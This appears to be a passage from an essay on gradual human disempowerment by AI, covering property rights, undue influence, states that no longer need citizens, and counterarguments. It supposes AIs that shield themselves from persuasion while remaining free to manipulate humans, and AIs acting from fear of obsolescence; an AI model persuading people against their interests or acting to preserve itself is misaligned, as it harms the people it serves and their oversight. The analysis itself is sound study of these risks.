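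Weaker AIs could also ask for protection that covered only AIs, which would keep them safe from stronger persuaders while leaving them free to persuade humans. An AI of middling ability has reason to prefer this arrangement unless it expects to lose its own protection later, so its preference depends partly on how much it fears becoming obsolete. Rules that depend on the relationship between the parties would be harder to limit to AIs. For instance, the presumption of undue influence could help both Helen and an old AI that trusted a newer one as its adviser.

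### Institutions that no longer need people

All these protections depend on courts and governments to enforce them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such institutions have served people reasonably well largely because they needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AIs did all of this, a state could neglect its human citizens without losing anything. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He expects that the parts of society most focused on growth will come to see humans as "meddlesome parasites" and to think that humans' resources could support millions of more deserving virtual beings.

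Human property could then shrink even under laws that treated every owner alike. Suppose the state taxed all wealth at 5% a year, while AIs earned 10% on their investments and humans earned 4%. AI owners would still grow about 5% richer each year, so they would have little reason to object. Human owners would lose about 1% of their wealth each year, and most of it over a century. An index fund would protect them if the AIs' higher returns came from companies whose shares anyone could buy, but not if they came from private deals.

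*Gradual Disempowerment* offers oil-rich "rentier states" as evidence. These governments are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to answer less to their citizens. The evidence is mixed, because some of them, such as Kuwait, pay their citizens generously, and Norway found oil without becoming less democratic. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government depends less on its citizens. But all these states still need human officials and soldiers, so they don't show what would happen if a government needed no people at all.

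One reply from critics of the paper is that loyal AI advisers would warn people that they were losing their rights and tell them how to vote. Duvenaud considers this the best reason for hope, but he fears that it won't be enough, because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as before the First World War. Governments might also refuse to let citizens have AIs that would help them organise against the government.

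Barnett replies that losing relative power does not necessarily make anyone poorer. Britain's aristocrats lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, but many of them lived as well as before, and most other people eventually lived better. He adds that every individual is already helpless against the rest of humanity combined and relies on the law for protection. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the same aristocrats as a warning that owning capital does not preserve power. The two readings are compatible, since a family can keep its house after losing its influence over the law. The example is less reassuring about whether the family will still have the house later, especially if the new lawmakers want the land.

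Part of the disagreement is about how much of today's order to take for granted. Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), complains that economists often assume the basic structure of society will survive AI. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* more modestly defends studying the survival of property rights as one of many possible scenarios.

Even in that scenario, a state that had stopped caring about human owners could harm them without passing a hostile law. Clark County once left all its guardianship cases to one overworked judge. If a future state did the same with claims of undue influence, Helen would keep her right to recover the house but might die before anyone heard her case. AI owners who settled their disputes elsewhere would have no reason to complain about the delay.
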